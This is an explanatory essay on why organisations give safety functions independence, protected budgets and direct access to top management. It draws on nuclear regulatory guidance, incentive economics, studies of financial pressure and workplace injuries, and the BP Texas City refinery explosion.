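# Independence and budgets of safety divisions: why some organizations give safety teams direct access to top management

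## What is an independent safety function?

A safety function is the people in an organization whose job is to find, assess and challenge the risks that the rest of the organization creates. In a chemical company it might be a few dozen engineers who inspect pressure vessels and review changes to the plant. Banks have risk departments, nuclear operators have internal inspectors, and AI companies have teams that test models before release. None of these people make the product. Line management, the chain of managers responsible for output, cost and schedule, oversees that work. In a refinery, this chain runs from the shift supervisor through the plant manager to the chief executive.

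Line managers also carry the primary responsibility for safety, since they run the equipment and can fix it. Organizations add a separate function because these managers also have output and cost targets that can conflict with safety. The function is useful only if its staff can tell managers things they would rather not hear, so the staff need independence. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines "challenge" and "independence" for its inspectors in *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023). Challenge means questioning a decision and requiring a justification for it. Independence means freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to do the job without bias. ONR expects the challenger to have no line responsibility for the activity, no stake in it and no earlier part in the decision. For example, an engineer who designed a repair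 cannot give an independent view of it, however honest the engineer is.

### Major hazards and everyday injuries

Major-hazard safety, which the oil and chemical industries call process safety, deals with explosions, fires and toxic releases. These are rare and can kill many people at once, whereas the slips, falls and vehicle accidents covered by everyday injury prevention mostly hurt one person at a time. Process safety consists largely of engineering work such as corrosion checks, alarm tests and reviews of changes to equipment.

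A company can do well at one and badly at the other. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Hydrocarbons escaped and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, noted in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that the site's recorded injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average. In July 2004, site managers had presented a "best ever" injury rate to the visiting head of BP's refining and marketing business. Four months earlier, a ruptured pipe had caused a $30 million fire at the refinery, and in May a contractor had died in a fall. Two more workers died that September.

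The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable. Injury rates mostly reflect small, frequent accidents, so they hardly change while a pipe corrodes toward a failure that may happen once in decades. The US workplace safety regulator had encountered the same problem after a 1989 explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas. By the usual measures, the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing.

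This matters for independence because people tend to argue for what their employer measures and rewards. The CSB found that BP's incentive programs and plant goals used only injury measures. A safety department with those incentives had much more reason to press for fewer falls than for new piping.

### Solid and dotted lines

On an organization chart, a solid line connects an employee to the boss who controls their pay, tasks and career. A dotted line means that only information or advice passes between two people. A safety engineer at a plant might have a solid line to the plant manager and a dotted line to a head of safety at company headquarters. The head of safety can read the engineer's reports and offer guidance, but the plant manager appraises the engineer's performance.

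The process safety staff at Texas City did not report directly to the person who ran the site. From 2001 to 2004, according to the CSB, they reported to a shared services group that also served four neighboring chemical plants. BP had also disbanded the central process safety group it gained in its merger with Amoco and left most of that group's work to individual business units. *Texas City refinery explosion*, an opinion piece by the forensic engineer Sean Brady based on an investigation report, describes the position of the refinery's process safety manager, who understood the danger well enough to have co-authored an article on BP's failings at another refinery but worked under a health, safety and environment manager with little interest in process safety. The process safety manager also had no reporting line to the vice president for safety at headquarters, whose staff wrote standards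 for BP's sites but had no part in checking whether the sites met them.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much the organization chart matters. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who advised the CSB on Texas City, considers structure most important. Interviewed in *An alternate view on safety* (Furness, 2018), he called for a chief risk officer with real authority and a line to the chief executive. This executive would oversee risk without running the business that takes it. Hopkins regards most campaigns to change "safety culture" as a distraction from this. ONR, by contrast, warns its inspectors that structures and processes are not sufficient, and that leaders must also encourage people to challenge them. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Hopkins advises safety staff who have no support at the top to quit.

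### The three lines model

Many companies divide these duties according to the three lines model, which developed around banking and internal audit. The first line is the managers and staff who run the work and own its risks. The second line is the specialists who help them manage those risks and challenge how they do it, and the third is internal audit, which checks both and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published the current version in a position paper, IIA (2020), last updated in September 2024. Most safety functions belong to the second line, which according to the IIA is part of management. IIA's *The Three Lines Model* explains that this holds even for a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, because people who set risk limits and policies are "in the kitchen making sausages." Internal auditors are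 independent in a stricter sense, because they answer to the board, have unrestricted access to people and data, and plan their work without interference from managers. A safety function can therefore be independent of the plant it checks and still be part of the company's management. The model is popular, but Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. Schuett also records the criticism that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it.

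### Five questions about independence

A safety function can be independent in different ways, depending on which decisions about it are outside the control of the managers it checks. Five of these decisions matter most, and the same organization may let those managers control some of them but not others.

A safety function's independence depends partly on who appoints and dismisses its head. A plant manager with this power rarely needs to overrule the head of safety, because the manager can replace them with someone more agreeable.

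A manager who controls the safety function's budget can cut the number of inspections without disputing a finding. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), a voluntary guide from the UK nuclear industry, addresses this through a written mandate for the function. By endorsing the mandate, the chair of the board, the chief executive or someone of similar rank commits the company to provide enough people and money.

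A safety function's independence depends partly on who decides pay and promotion for its staff, including the inspectors as well as the head of safety. An inspector on loan from the production department who expects to return there in a year has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Under the same UK guide, members of the safety function should generally have bosses outside the operating side of the business.

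The guide calls for ways to escalate concerns outside the function's own chain of command, in case the head of safety is the obstacle. ONR also suggests that the function should be able to send managers a formal letter of concern, and that managers who decide not to act should record their reasons.

A safety function may have no power to stop work, may be able to stop a few defined steps, such as restarting a plant after maintenance, or may be able to stop any job that looks dangerous.

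Nuclear, naval, aviation and banking rules settle some of these questions. Elsewhere the company decides, and it may make the safety team independent in one respect but not in another. For example, a head of safety whom only the board can dismiss may still have to ask the plant manager to pay for each inspection.

### One shutdown request at two plants

Alder and Birch are two fictional chemical plants that make the same solvent. Each has twelve safety staff with the same training. Alder's safety staff report to the plant manager, while Birch's report to a corporate head of safety, who works directly under the chief executive.

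| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head of safety? | Plant manager | Chief executive |
| Who sets the safety budget? | Plant manager | Corporate head of safety, within a total the chief executive approves |
| Who decides safety staff's pay and promotion? | Plant manager | Corporate head of safety |
| Who hears concerns? | Plant manager | Plant manager, corporate head of safety, chief executive |
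| What can safety staff stop? | Nothing on their own authority | Nothing on their own authority |

In May, an inspector at each plant finds that the wall of a pipe carrying hot solvent is thinner than the design allows. The next planned maintenance stop is in September. Replacing the pipe now would require a nine-day shutdown costing $4 million. The safety staff estimate that the pipe will probably hold until September, but that there is a 1 in 200 chance of a rupture, which would cost $1.5 billion. The expected loss from waiting is therefore $7.5 million, nearly twice the cost of the shutdown, not counting possible deaths.

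At Alder the inspector goes to the plant's safety manager, who takes the request to the plant manager. The plant is behind on output, and the plant manager asks how firm the 1 in 200 is. It is a rough estimate. The plant manager then asks whether weekly thickness readings would be enough until September, and the safety manager, whose appraisal is due in June, agrees that they would. Nobody has lied or broken a rule. The monthly report to headquarters lists a pipe "under observation," and the chief executive never learns that there was a decision to make.

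At Birch the plant manager gives the same answer for the same reasons. The senior safety engineer on site disagrees and calls the corporate head of safety, who takes the matter to the chief executive the next morning. The chief executive hears both sides and may order the shutdown or back the plant manager. If the plant keeps running, someone who is responsible for the whole company has knowingly accepted the risk, and there is a record of it.

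The reporting line does not determine the outcome. Birch's head of safety could let the matter drop, and its chief executive also has financial targets. A plant manager at Alder who took thin pipes seriously could shut the unit down that afternoon, sooner than anyone at Birch. The companies differ in how many people must ignore the problem for it to go unaddressed. At Alder, that takes only the plant manager and one subordinate whose career the plant manager controls.

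Events similar to the Alder version preceded the March 2004 fire at Texas City. According to the CSB, an inspector recommended in 2003 that the refinery examine a furnace's outlet piping, and nobody did. Workers later found thinning pipe near the end of a maintenance shutdown. The refinery restarted the unit without repairing the pipe, which then ruptured. BP's own investigators wrote of an "intimidation to meet schedule and budget."

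Birch could lose much of its advantage if just one row of the table changed and the plant manager paid for inspections out of the plant's budget. After losing the argument in May, the plant manager could drop the thickness survey from next year's plan. Without the survey, the next thin pipe would not lead to a request that anyone could escalate.

### Advice, direct access and stop authority

Alder's safety staff could only advise. Birch's staff also had direct access, the right to take a concern to the chief executive or the board without a line manager's permission. Neither team had stop authority, the power to halt or delay an operation, launch or release. Companies often describe a safety function as "empowered" without saying which of these powers it has.

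ONR also distinguishes advice from independent challenge. Advisers often share responsibility for the activity they advise on. A safety engineer who helps a manager plan a repair can prevent mistakes, but somebody else should judge the plan. ONR therefore wants a clear separation between the staff who support line managers and the staff who challenge them, if necessary in different teams.

ONR expects an independent function to be able, if necessary, to "advise management that activities should be halted," which leaves the decision with management. It expects more at hold points, which are stages that work may not pass without a formal release. Inspectors look for arrangements that require the function's agreement at these points, for example before a plant returns to service. The Safety Directors Forum describes a weaker practice, in which the business may ask the function to concur with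 a critical decision but can also choose not to ask. These limits on the function's authority probably exist partly because ONR insists that it must not take over line management's primary responsibility for safety.

Even full authority to stop work has no effect unless someone uses it. After a fatal incident at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, the CSB found that the refinery had failed to shut down or idle the unit in time, "through the use of stop work authority or otherwise" (Insurance Journal, 2024). At Texas City, consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the 2005 explosion heard many stories of dangerous conditions that persisted after workers had pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come down now." The site's safety plan for that year listed incidents that went unreported "in fear of consequences." An operator with a formal right to halt a unit still has to consider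 how the manager who decides on their next promotion will react.

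## Why does short-term financial pressure wear safety down?

Production pressure (the push to meet output, cost and schedule targets) can weaken safety even where nobody is reckless. A manager who cuts a safety program sees the savings in this year's accounts. The harm may never come, or may come years later, when someone else runs the plant.

### Savings now, losses later

Suppose the manager of a chemical plant cancels inspections that cost $2 million a year, and this raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 0.5% to 1%. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the cost, rises from $5 million to $10 million a year. The company saves $2 million a year but adds $5 million a year in expected losses.

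The manager is unlikely to learn this from experience. Over three years, the chance of no accident is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, compared with about 98.5% with the inspections. The manager will therefore most likely leave the job with $6 million in savings and no accident, the same outcome as if the inspections had been worthless. The successor inherits a budget that no longer has money for the inspections.

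In a real plant the delay would probably be longer, since a pipe that nobody inspects can take years to corrode. The risk might hardly change in the first year and reach 1% only after the manager had left.

The manager also has much less to lose than the company. Suppose the manager gets a bonus of 2% of any savings, or $40,000 a year, and would lose $3 million in future pay if there were a disaster. The extra 0.5% chance of a disaster costs the manager an average of $15,000 a year. The cut therefore leaves the manager $25,000 a year better off on average, even though the company loses money before counting the workers and neighbors who might die.

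Accident records are not much more useful at headquarters than at a single plant. A company that made the same cut at ten plants would expect one disaster every ten years instead of one every twenty, but it would still have a 37% chance of having no disasters in a decade. Its chief executive therefore could not judge the cut by waiting to see what happened, and would need an engineer's estimate of what the inspections had been preventing. The staff best able to give that estimate are those whose work the plant manager has just cut.

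In the MIT doctoral thesis *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, Marais (2005) traces the apparent conflict between performance and safety to these different time horizons. Companies measure performance over months but observe safety only indirectly, over many years. A longer horizon reduces the conflict but does not eliminate it. Over 30 years, dropping the inspections would save the plant $60 million but add $150 million in expected losses. If the inspections cost $8 million a year, however, cutting them would save money even in the long run, and the case for keeping them would have to rest on the lives at stake. Some safety spending is poor value, which is one reason managers can question any particular item in good faith.

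### Drift toward the boundary

The plant manager in this example makes one deliberate cut. Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described a slower process in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), in which many people make small adjustments and nobody decides to accept more risk. His account is now a standard explanation of how organizations become unsafe.

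Rasmussen pictured an organization's daily work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives the staff more work than they can do, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe. Inside the space, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs, and they try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of molecules in a gas.

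Two pressures tend to push the random movements toward the safety boundary. Managers try to lower costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for ways to save effort to avoid overload. For example, a crew that finds a quicker way to do a check will probably keep using it if nothing goes wrong.

Skipping a safety check usually doesn't cause an accident, because hazardous plants have several layers of protection. A tank might have a level alarm, a relief valve and an operator who watches the gauge. If the alarm fails, the other two can still prevent a spill, so the failure has no visible effect. Whether one person can safely skip a check depends on what people in other departments have skipped, and nobody knows about all of it. Rasmussen concluded that when cost pressure dominates, layered defenses are likely to deteriorate systematically.

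His main example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Excess loads and passenger numbers had reduced the ship's stability. The berth at Zeebrugge required a different docking procedure, and the crew was working under time pressure. People in different departments had made the decisions behind these conditions, each trying to keep costs down. On this view, preventing the final mistake would not have been enough, because another ordinary variation in somebody's work would probably have set off an accident later.

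A good safety record can make this drift worse. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson write that organizations move investment from safety to performance as a system comes to seem safer. Their example of long decline is the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a toxic gas leak in December 1984 killed at least 2,000 people. The Indian government blamed improper maintenance. Marais and Leveson argue that the plant had been moving toward high risk for many years, until almost any change in routine could lead to an accident.

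Researchers later built a computer simulation of Rasmussen's model, which reproduced the behavior he described in a variety of scenarios. Under pressure to improve performance, the simulated organization's idea of acceptable work shifted until the organization was operating at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. Other modelers have added a regulator, and in their simulations a long period without disasters makes the regulator trust the company more and check it less. They call this a "confidence trap." INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, applies this idea to Boeing and the US aviation regulator before the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

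These simulations show that the explanation is coherent, but not that the process it describes is common. Rasmussen drew his evidence largely from disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, and did not compare them with companies that faced the same pressure and had no accident. His diagram also has no units, so a plant manager cannot use it to calculate how close the plant is to the boundary. *Going Solid*, a paper that applies the model to patient safety, presents it as descriptive rather than normative.

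Rasmussen also did not conclude that companies need a separate safety function. He thought safety campaigns could counter cost pressure only while they lasted, and he preferred to make the boundary visible to the people doing the work. He expected that once regulators set safety goals instead of detailed rules, safety would become one criterion among several in ordinary decisions, and the traditional separate safety organization would become obsolete.

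This fits poorly with the rest of his account, because line managers who weigh safety against cost are under the same pressure that he blamed for the drift. He also wrote that no control system performs better than its "measuring channel," and a manager with a cost target has a reason to cut back on measurement. His argument supports leaving everyday safety decisions with the people who run the plant, but it gives less reason to let them decide how closely anyone else checks the results.

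### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Bonuses can strengthen the pressure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the problem in a 1991 article, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In a simple version of their model, an employee divides effort between output, which the employer can measure, and safety, which it cannot. The employer pays a salary and a bonus:

pay = β + α × measured output

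Here β is the fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. Most people will do some safety work without a bonus, because they care about it or find it interesting. But a higher α means that they give up more money for each hour they spend on it. If the employer can measure output accurately, the best bonus rate is

α = B₁ − s × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour of effort on output, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on safety, and s is the amount of safety work lost for each extra hour spent on output. So the bonus should equal the value of the extra output minus the value of the safety work it displaces. The full formula reduces the bonus further if output is hard to measure and the employee dislikes uncertain pay.

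Suppose an extra hour on output is worth $100 and an extra hour on safety is worth $150. If each additional hour on output takes 24 minutes from safety work, s is 0.4 and the best bonus is $40 an hour. If it takes 42 minutes, s is 0.7 and the formula gives minus $5, so the employer would do better to pay a flat salary, even though it can measure output perfectly and wants more of it.

Because employees on flat salaries may produce less, Holmström and Milgrom also considered how to divide the work among them. They found that an employer should group tasks that are easy to measure into some jobs and tasks that are hard to measure into others. The plant manager can then have a large production bonus while the inspectors receive flat salaries. The inspectors lose no pay by reporting a thin pipe, as they could if they shared the production bonus.

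This is probably the clearest economic argument for a separate safety function, but some safety tasks have to stay with line management. Separate inspectors can tell the plant manager about the pipe, but only someone in line management can decide to run the plant more slowly or bring a shutdown forward, and a large production bonus still discourages those decisions.

Paying managers for safety can also fail if the company measures only part of it. BP's injury-based incentives rewarded one measurable safety task but, like a production bonus, did not reward the upkeep of pipes and alarms.

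### Financial pressure and workplace injuries

Several studies have tested whether financial pressure makes workplaces more dangerous, using the injury records that US employers must keep. The largest with full published details is *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016). Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury data to the accounts of 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009, producing 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces. Their main analysis followed the same workplaces over time and allowed for changes in each industry and state.

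Injuries rose when companies had more debt. After a company's ratio of debt to assets increased by one standard deviation (about 22 percentage points), its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. For injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, the increase was 6.5%. Cohn and Wardlaw note that these effects are larger than existing estimates of the effect of government safety inspections that impose penalties. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt. Cash flow had no clear relationship with injuries when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself.

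Debt and injuries could still share a cause, such as bad management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injury rate for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits | Companies with foreign profits gained cash | 8.7% lower |
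| Credit crisis of 2007–2008 | Companies with much debt falling due lost cash | 11.9% higher |
| Oil price changes, 2002–2009 | Oil producers gained cash when prices rose, some of which they could spend at their other workplaces | 8.4% lower as cash rose |

The individual tests have weaknesses. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces, owned by 19 companies. In the credit crisis test, injury trends at the affected and unaffected workplaces already differed before the crisis. The tax holiday gives the best comparison, because the two groups were similar and their injury rates had changed in nearly the same way beforehand. The three events affected mostly different companies, so some other factor is unlikely to have produced the same pattern each time.

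The cuts may also have hurt shareholders. Companies' market value relative to their assets was 6.1% lower after a one-standard-deviation rise in injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs roughly $99,000, though they warn that this figure rests on many assumptions. A company short of cash may skip safety spending that would pay for itself later.

Pressure from the stock market may have a similar effect. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined companies whose profits exactly met or just beat analysts' forecasts. Such companies are more likely than others to have cut spending or increased production to reach the forecast. The data covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces. OHS Insider reported that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat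 forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at the others. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12% in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

They found signs of two causes. At companies that only just reached their targets, injuries were higher where the company had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where each employee produced more, which suggests faster work or longer hours. The link between just reaching targets and injuries was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. This suggests that financial pressure does less damage when injuries cost the company money soon or when someone outside management can object.

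Many loans include covenants, which are conditions such as a maximum level of debt. Lenders gain more power over a company that breaks one. In *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023) used a regression discontinuity design to compare companies just on either side of such a limit, which should be similar in most other ways. Injuries and illnesses rose after violations, and they rose more at companies that had trouble raising money or had less active unions.

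Investor attention is not always harmful, however. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017) found that injury rates improved after private equity firms bought companies, and attributed this to relief from short-term pressure. Such purchases often add debt, so the result does not fully fit the finding that debt raises injuries. Safety seems to suffer when managers need to find money quickly, and debt and earnings targets are only two possible causes of that need.

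### From everyday injuries to disasters

Most workplace injuries are sprains, bruises and cuts, and their leading causes are contact with objects, falls and overexertion. These studies show that companies under financial pressure tend to hurt more workers in these ways. None of the studies measured disasters, so they do not show whether the same companies have more explosions.

Financial pressure may raise the risk of disasters more than it raises injuries. An injury appears in the records within days and can soon cost the company money, while a missed pipe inspection may have no visible effect for a decade. If companies let even injuries rise when money is short, they may cut less visible work more deeply. But a company could also keep its reported injuries low and save on everything else, and a study that relied on injuries would then miss the cuts. Such a study would have counted the Texas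 City refinery as a safe workplace before its explosion.

Injury figures also depend on what people report. Marais and Leveson describe how reports of near-collisions tripled when the US Federal Aviation Administration gave immunity from prosecution to pilots who reported them, then fell to a sixth when it withdrew the immunity. If workers at a company under pressure are afraid to report injuries, the records will understate the effect of the pressure and could even show an improvement.

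Testing the effect on disasters directly would require a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the yearly accident risk from 0.5% to 1%, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 4,700 plant-years with the inspections and another 4,700 without them, or 470 similar plants in each group for ten years.

Airlines are easier to compare, because many do similar work and investigators record their accidents in detail. Cohn and Wardlaw cite two studies, published in 1990 and 1997, which found that airlines with lower operating margins were more likely to have serious accidents. They also cite a study of Chinese coal mining in which companies with more debt had more workplace deaths. In nuclear power, however, Feinstein (1989) used bond ratings to measure owners' financial strength and found no evidence that economic incentives affected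 safety. Nuclear plants may differ because regulators leave their managers less freedom to cut. For refineries and chemical plants, the case that financial pressure leads to disasters still rests mainly on the argument that losses from cuts come later, and on accident investigations, including those that described cost-cutting at BP and budget cuts at NASA.

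## What does direct access to top management change?

In a large company, a warning normally goes up through line management, and each manager on the way can pass it on, soften it or withhold it. With direct access, the safety team can also take the warning straight to top management.

### How warnings get lost

Suppose an engineer finds a hazard, and four managers stand between the engineer and the chief executive. If each manager passes on a valid warning with probability 0.7, the chance that it reaches the chief executive is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. About three out of four valid warnings never reach the chief executive, even though every manager passes on most of the valid warnings they receive.

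Now suppose the engineer can also call a head of safety who reports to the chief executive, and that this route works 70% of the time whatever the managers do. The warning is lost only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.76 × 0.3, or about 23%. The chance that it gets through rises from 24% to 77%.

The second route also brings false alarms to top management, because engineers sometimes worry about things that turn out to be harmless. If each of the four managers passes on a groundless warning with probability 0.2, 0.16% of groundless warnings reach the top. If a head of safety who also passes on 20% of them reports directly to top management, about 20% get through.

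Whether this is a good trade depends on how many warnings are valid and what the chief executive does with them. Suppose engineers raise 100 warnings a year and 10 are valid. Through the managers alone, the chief executive hears about 2 valid warnings and almost no groundless ones. With the direct line, the chief executive hears about 8 valid warnings and 18 groundless ones. The line is worthwhile if the benefit of hearing one more valid warning is at least 3.4 times the harm done by a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet if a false alarm takes up an afternoon of a second engineer's time. It is much harder to meet if every warning leads to a nine-day shutdown, so direct access is easier to justify than stop authority for people who are often wrong. But with the direct line, seven in ten of the warnings that reach the chief executive are groundless, and a busy chief executive may stop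 listening.

A company can also change the routes in other ways:

| Route to the chief executive | Valid warnings that arrive | Groundless warnings that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Four managers | 24% | 0.2% |
| Two managers | 49% | 4% |
| Four managers and a direct line | 77% | 20% |
| Four managers and a direct line whose head passes on only 5% of groundless warnings | 77% | 5% |
| Four managers and a direct line that hears only what the first manager passes on | 56% | 4% |

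Removing two layers of management helps, but less than giving the safety team direct access to top management. The arrangement in the fourth row is the best of the five, and it requires a head of safety who can tell a dangerous pipe from a harmless one. This is a reason to give technical specialists direct access.

### Decisions in series and in parallel

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analyzed the same trade-off for investment projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They assumed that everyone sometimes rejects good projects and accepts bad ones, and studied how these errors combine in different organizations. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer in turn approves it. In what they called a polyarchy, one approval is enough, because a second reviewer can take up a project that the first has turned down.

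Their earlier article, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), contains the simplest version, with two reviewers. If each approves a project with probability p, the chance that it goes ahead is

hierarchy: p²

polyarchy: p + (1 − p) × p = p(2 − p)

With probabilities of 0.7 for good projects and 0.2 for bad ones, the hierarchy accepts 49% of the good and 4% of the bad. The polyarchy accepts 91% and 36%. For any p between 0 and 1, the hierarchy turns down more good projects and the polyarchy lets through more bad ones. The difference between the two formulas is 2p(1 − p), so the polyarchy earns more when

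α × x₁ × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) × x₂ × p₂(1 − p₂)

Here α is the share of projects that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good project and x₂ is the loss from a bad one. One reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂.

Approving a safety warning means passing it up the hierarchy. The share of warnings that are valid, α, may be small, but the value of acting on a valid one, x₁, can be that of preventing an explosion, while x₂ is only the cost of checking something that was fine. This difference favors giving warnings parallel routes to top management, and direct access provides one.

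Dangerous work should go ahead only if the plant manager and the safety function both approve it. Wrongly approving the restart of a damaged unit can destroy it, while wrongly refusing loses a few days of output. The hold points that Britain's nuclear regulator looks for work this way.

### What makes both routes fail together

The 77% figure holds only if the two routes fail for unrelated reasons, but often the same thing blocks both. In the last row of the table, the head of safety learns about hazards only from the first manager, so anything that manager withholds is lost on both routes. If a plant manager sets the safety engineer's pay, the engineer may stay quiet on the same occasions as the plant manager. And if the plant manager has canceled the survey that would have found the thin pipe, there is no finding to report by either route.

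A company can also decide in advance that a subject does not concern top management. In *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo cite the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The operator, TEPCO, had never listed a severe nuclear accident among its risks. It explained that the department at the plant was responsible for nuclear safety, so the subject did not belong in the records of its central risk meetings. After the accident, TEPCO set up an internal safety function that reported directly to the board.

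A direct line may also change how managers behave. A plant manager who expects the chief executive to hear about the pipe anyway has a reason to report it first, but another might leave all the reporting to the safety staff. The managers' probability of 0.7 could therefore rise or fall once the line exists, and the arithmetic doesn't show which.

### BP before the Texas City explosion

In BP's refining business, bad news was left out of reports as they moved up the company, and executives did little about the clear warnings they received. BP ran each refinery as a separate commercial business under a business unit leader responsible for profit, cost and safety. Each leader signed a performance contract that helped determine their bonus. In the Texas City bonus plan, cost counted for half and safety for a tenth.

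Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had a central process safety group that reported to the senior vice president in charge of Amoco's oil business. BP disbanded the group after merging with Amoco in 1999, and voluntary committees replaced it. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (the Baker panel) described the result as "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategic decisions.

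BP's rules called for each business unit leader to send the group chief executive a yearly safety report. According to the CSB, the reports went instead to the refining vice president's staff, who merged them. Managers of the wider refining and marketing division then used the merged material to compile another report for the chief executive. In the report for 2004, they described "real advancements" in safety and left out the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City that year.

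Cost targets passed down from top management without any such loss. In 1999 the group chief executive told BP's businesses to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001, and the head of refining and marketing made clear to refinery leaders that this was a directive. One refinery leader considered the cut unsafe after years of reductions and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City's managers cut costs by 23% in one year. They reduced maintenance, engineering and inspection staff, fire drills and training courses. Spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45%. The central training department eventually shrank from 28 people to 8.

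The leader who refused could do so partly because BP left so many decisions to its refineries. Decentralization can let a plant resist a bad order from headquarters, but it can also keep headquarters from learning that a plant is badly run.

The refinery's decline began before BP took over. Capital spending there fell by 84% from 1992 to 2000, and for most of those years Amoco's central safety organization still existed. Amoco's standards required a safer system, such as a flare to burn off escaping gas, whenever the company made major changes to one of its old vent stacks. But when Amoco replaced one of these stacks in 1997, it installed another without a flare, and that stack later released the fuel for the explosion. The central safety group had access to a senior vice president, but this was not enough to make the company follow its own rule.

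### Warnings that reached London

BP's senior executives heard about the poor condition of the Texas City refinery. In 2002 a new director of BP's sites in the area found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a review. The reviewers counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and warned of a possible major accident. Executives in London received the findings, and the group's vice president for refining asked how the site had got "into such a poor state." A second review attributed the refinery's condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. That October the vice president told refinery leaders that refining was in financial "crisis mode," and BP's refining leadership warned them to hold down spending.

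In August 2004 the process safety manager at BP's Texas City refinery told site managers that the refinery accounted for over 90% of the company's losses from refining process accidents that year. A presentation to BP's refining leaders in September placed the refinery in the high-risk category. Late that year, group refining leaders asked for another 25% budget cut. The Texas City business unit leader argued against it and won back less than half of the money.

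When two vice presidents visited Houston in February 2005, refinery managers told them about the previous year's deaths, the poor condition of the equipment and employees' fears that production came before safety. The managers also asked for $41 million more in the 2006 budget. The group's vice president for safety in refining told investigators that BP's executives had considered stepping in further but did not because injury rates had improved.

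Information lost on its way up through managers therefore explains only part of the failure. The chief executive's written report left out the worst news, but the executives one or two levels below had most of it. They misread it, or gave it less weight than the budget. A process safety specialist at their level could have told them that a lower injury rate was no evidence that the pipes were sound. Nobody on BP's board had a background in refinery operations or process safety either. It is much less certain that executives who had the 2002 review and still cut spending would have listened to such a specialist.

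### The explosion and the investigations

On the morning of March 23, 2005, operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed. The tower's level instrument covered only the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was at 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed to sound.

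The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened the relief valves below. Fuel shot out of the vent stack and formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited at 1:20 p.m. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the base of the stack.

Much of the relevant information had never been reported. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the instrument's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and operators had not reported it. The vent stack had released flammable material eight times before. The CSB found no record of three of these releases in any BP database, and the company had investigated only two as safety incidents. Direct access to the chief executive would not have helped safety staff raise events they did not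 know about.

The CSB blamed the explosion on cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure from BP's group executives, as well as weak oversight by the board. The Baker panel examined safety at all five of BP's US refineries rather than the causes of the explosion, and it found significant process safety problems at each. This makes it harder to blame the accident on one badly run site.

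The panel and the CSB both wanted BP's board to have better information. The panel recommended an independent monitor who would report to the board for five years, according to CBS News. The CSB called for a board member with expertise in process safety. When the CSB announced its preliminary findings in October 2006, BP agreed that the accident had been preventable, but a spokesman told the Oil & Gas Journal that the company did not understand the basis for some of the CSB's comments (*Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*).

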